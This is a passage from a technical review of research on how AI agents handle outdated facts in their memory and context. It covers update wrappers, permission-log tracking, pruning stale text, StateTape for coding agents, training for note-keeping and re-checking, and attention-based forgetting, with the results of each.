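| Full StateMem without instructions to recompute | 30.1% |

Marking replaced facts helped most. The interference explanation predicts this, since the old value no longer appears in the model's input, but marking also removes the need to work out which value is current. The instruction to recompute added about six points, which fits the idea that models don't work out consequences unless told to.

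The dependency flags helped on the kinds of question they were meant for, but in long conversations they lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on questions whose old answer was still correct. The model apparently treated a flag meaning "check this" as a sign that the answer had changed.

### Does the update have to happen early?

CUPMEM and StateMem do most of their work when news arrives. Fan and colleagues also tried doing it all when the question arrives, with a method they call a wrapper. The model receives the conversation along with whatever an existing memory system retrieved. Before answering, it writes up to 250 words tracing each relevant value from its first mention through every change. It then follows four rules:

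- A later value replaces an earlier one.
- A standing rule outranks a single past decision.
- The model recalculates totals and other derived values instead of quoting them.
- A fact expires only if something in the text replaced it or it had an end date.

The control was an equally long set of general notes on the question, written from the same text. The table shows accuracy for the memory system Mem0 on 60 cases from their benchmark.

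| | Mem0 alone | With general notes | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.0% | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.3% | 56.7% | 71.7% |

Across six memory systems and both models, the wrapper raised accuracy by 31.7 to 66.6 points, which was 15.0 to 31.7 points more than the general notes did. On LongMemEval, which wasn't designed around these mistakes, the tracing added 11.7 to 25.0 points over the notes for Qwen, but between −5 and +5 for DeepSeek. The four rules closely match the traps in Fan and colleagues' benchmark, so the larger gains are probably near the most such a method could achieve.

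The wrapper also did far better than StateMem on the same scenarios (at least 56.7% against 28.3% with Qwen), even though it shows the model every old value again. So old values can't do much harm if the text also makes clear which one is current.

Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, located the failure more precisely. They had models read a log in which services gain and lose permission to write to a database, then say whether a given service could currently write. Qwen2.5-14B was right 83% of the time after 8 events and 48% after 256, where guessing would give 50%. Having the model keep a running list of permissions didn't help. By the end, the list mentioned the permission in question in only 8 of 80 cases, though the model had room to spare. It had dropped entries it had classed as inactive and never restored them.

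Yet the same model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 log lines correctly when it saw them one at a time. When a simple program applied those interpretations to a table and the model only had to read the result, accuracy at 256 events was 80%, and 89% with Qwen2.5-32B. When two models had to apply the interpreted updates themselves, they scored 58% and 59%. They understood each change but often failed to keep the record correct. The situation-model explanation predicts this, and so does the long-task explanation, since a model that rewrites its list many times has many chances to lose an entry.

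Early updating wasn't essential here either, since a method that kept the whole log and picked out the relevant lines once it knew the question did as well as the table at 256 events. Stronger models can also handle much longer logs without help. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was right 95% of the time at 256 events and 87% at 1,024, compared with 99% for the table at both lengths. The leading models of late 2026 may well handle even longer logs.

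But the program has to follow the right rule. In some of these logs, a recent message from a junior source shouldn't override an older one from a senior source. Guo and Guo's own version of StateMem did little better than guessing in such cases, because it used the latest message regardless of its source.

### Taking old text out of the context

The interference explanation most plainly predicts that deleting old statements will help agents answer correctly. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two memory stores on 892 real facts that change, such as which team a player is on. One store discards some old statements and the other keeps everything. When the statements carried no dates, two models were 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points more accurate with one store than with the other. Both stores ranked the same statement first for every question, so the lower-ranked statements must have caused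 the difference.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports a similar effect. Its system retires the old value of a fact when a new one arrives. Turning this off cut accuracy from 99% to 33%, and the model made up answers in 25% of cases, up from 4%.

Neither result has to come from competition. If someone shows us "Room 4" and "Room 7" with no dates, we can't tell which is current, no matter how good our memory is. Deleting the old value supplies the missing information. A stricter test would show the dates and then delete the old values.

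Guo and Guo's results count against interference as the main cause in their task. They separately varied the number of events about the permission being tested and the number about other permissions. Going from 3 to 17 events about the same permission hardly changed how well two Qwen models told valid permissions from invalid ones. Adding events about other permissions and lengthening the log each lowered the models' scores by 0.07 to 0.13, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The renaming experiment described earlier showed that old values can cause errors, but in this log the amount of other material mattered more.

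For coding agents, Yu and colleagues built StateTape, which uses the agent's own edits to find outdated text. It keeps a map of the project's functions and the calls between them. After each edit, it compares the new map with the old one and picks out everything in the context about a function whose code or calls have changed. For each item, a small model then chooses whether to insert the current version, delete the item and leave a note saying what changed, ask the agent to rerun a test, or leave the item alone. StateTape also follows calls outward from the edit, up to two steps, to find code the agent hasn't read but will probably need.

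Yu and colleagues compared StateTape with four other methods, using six agents and three sets of programming tasks. The average gains over an unmodified agent across all 18 combinations of agent and task set were as follows.

| Method | What it does to the context | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides tool results once they reach a certain age | 1.4 |
| Summary | Summarizes the history when it gets long | 1.0 |
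| CORVUS | Inserts the current text of chosen files at every step | 1.1 |
| Text-only manager | Has a model read the history and drop what looks useless or expired | 1.7 |
| StateTape | Updates what an edit has made false and fetches related code | 3.6 |

StateTape came first in every combination, though often by a small margin. On SWE-EVO, the set of 48 tasks that the TraceBench runs came from, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30 tasks with StateTape and 28 without it.

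Masking resembles Anthropic's recommendation to delete old tool results. It removes text based on age, so it deletes old text that is still true and keeps recent text that the latest edit has made false. That may be why it improves results less than StateTape does.

StateTape supplies new code as well as removing old text, so its gain doesn't come from removal alone. In one partial test, StateTape ran without the small model and applied only its default actions to items that an edit had affected. Claude Sonnet 5 then gained an average of 2.9 points over the unmodified agent, compared with 4.9 for the full method. Dealing with falsified text thus accounts for more than half of the gain, but this includes replacing old code with new. The interference explanation predicts that agents improve when the old version is removed, and the updating-cost explanation predicts that they improve when they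 see the new version without having to ask for it.

A harness that notices when somebody else has changed a file could either warn the agent or insert the new text. A warning alone may not be enough, because in the clinic task a reminder with a link almost never led to a correct booking, while showing the new location nearly always did.

### Training agents to keep their notes current

Some researchers have tried to train models to update outdated information. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) gave models conversations from LongMemEval in which a fact changes. The model read one session at a time, rewrote its notes, which were limited to 300 characters, and never saw the session again. On 78 questions, GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time with the full text and 77% with only its notes.

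Patel then made the conversations about 24 times as long, from roughly 2 sessions to 48, and tested GPT-4.1 mini on 25 of the questions. Accuracy with notes fell from 68% to 28%, and stayed at 28% when Patel also let the notes be 24 times as long. Patel didn't test the model on the full text at this length, so we don't know how much of the fall comes from having to keep notes.

In most of the mistakes, the notes had either lost the relevant fact or kept an old value, but Patel doesn't give separate figures for the two. One agent, asked how many Korean restaurants the user had tried, answered that the user hadn't mentioned any. It had lost the fact, so this wasn't a stale belief. The extra sessions in the longer conversations were about other things, so a build-up of old values doesn't explain the fall. Gradual loss of facts over many rewrites could explain it, as in Guo and Guo's permission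 lists. Without comparison questions about facts that never changed, we can't say that updating is the difficult part.

To see whether training could help, Patel rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for giving the current value at the end of 2,000 artificial conversations. Its accuracy on the real questions rose from 9.0% to 16.7%, or from 7 right answers to 13. This was a single training run, and a difference of six answers could be due to chance. The reward also depended only on the answer being correct, so the model may have learned to take better notes in general.

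### Training agents to look again

Cheng and colleagues trained models on the other half of the problem, which is deciding when to repeat a look-up. Written instructions had done little for most of their models. Using conversations that people had judged, they showed each model two possible responses, one that used the tool again and one that answered directly. The training made the model favour the response people preferred, and gave more weight to that preference where the judges agreed more strongly.

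After training on 50 scenarios, five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters all improved greatly on the other 26. The score counts both needless and missed look-ups as errors, so a model couldn't have improved just by checking more often.

This is the best evidence that models fail to look again because they haven't learned when to do so. The timestamps were already in the text before training, and training didn't make tool calls any easier. The result also fits the gating theory described earlier, in which a learner finds out from experience when to let new information in. But the models may have learned only a crude rule, such as "look again after an hour or more." The waits in the test came from the same ranges as those in training, so that rule might have worked fairly well without any sense of how quickly stock prices or regulations change.

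### Changing how the model reads its context

The repairs so far leave the model's attention as it is. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposes changing it, with a design called SleepGate that takes its inspiration from how the brain may weaken some memories during sleep. One part of the model detects when a later entry replaces an earlier one. Another gives each entry $i$ a retention score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The model then adjusts the entry's attention score before turning it into a weight:

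$$s_i' = s_i + \beta \log r_i$$

This multiplies the entry's weight by $r_i^{\beta}$. Xie set $\beta$ to 5, so an entry with a retention score of 0.5 keeps about 3% of its original weight, and one with a score of 0.01 keeps a ten-billionth. SleepGate leaves the old value in place and reduces its weight, whereas the delta rule overwrites it.

Xie tested the idea with meaningless symbols instead of language, on a model with 793,344 parameters, thousands of times smaller than the smallest models in most of these studies. The model received a series of values for one item and had to output the last one.

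| Number of values | SleepGate | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 2.5% |

The first row undermines the comparison. With only one value there is nothing to forget, yet the ordinary model still failed 92% of the time. It had never learned the basic task, so its low scores in the later rows don't measure interference. SleepGate's advantage must come largely from something other than reducing interference, perhaps the way Xie trained it.

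When a series had 30 values, SleepGate answered with an old one 62% of the time. Xie suggests that the 29 old values together still drew too much attention. But if each old value had a retention score of 0.01 and all the values started with similar attention scores, the old ones together would have about three billionths of the current value's weight. The model more likely failed to identify which values were old. It also had little training on series this long, which were introduced only at the end.

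Xie tested a version without the step that merges related memories, the part modelled on memory replay during sleep. The experiment shows that a very small model can learn to ignore up to about nine old values when they are pointed out during training, but not that sleep is a good guide to repairing large models.

### What deleting and re-checking cost

Deleting context can remove information an agent still needs. In the TraceBench runs, Claude Code held an average of 4,823 tokens that it needed for its next edit, along with much more that it didn't. Keeping only the ten most recent items would have removed 87% of the needed text. StateTape removed 33% of it, while still clearing about three quarters of the unneeded text. An agent can reread a file if it detects that something is missing, but a memory system that has overwritten a conversation usually can't recover it.

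The agent may also need the old value, for instance to restore an earlier definition or to find the projector it ordered for Room 4. How the system stores the history seems to matter. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), 72 of 81 answers were correct when the memory kept each version as a separate dated record, and 79 were correct when it kept the history in ordinary prose. The paper attributes the difference to the separate records, which put replaced values back in front of the model. Fan and colleagues' wrapper also shows old values, but in one sequence that ends with the current value. Both results favour the single note suggested earlier, which records the old and new rooms together.

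Re-checking everything also uses many tokens. Inserting the full text of every file the agent had looked at would have added about 64,600 tokens at each edit in the TraceBench runs and supplied 51% of the code the agent was missing. StateTape added 6,500 tokens and supplied 68%. It could be this selective because it relies on the agent's own edits being the only changes to the code. That condition doesn't hold for a shared calendar, which other people can change. When a colleague moves the review, the agent has made no edit that could trigger an update, so it still has to decide when to look.
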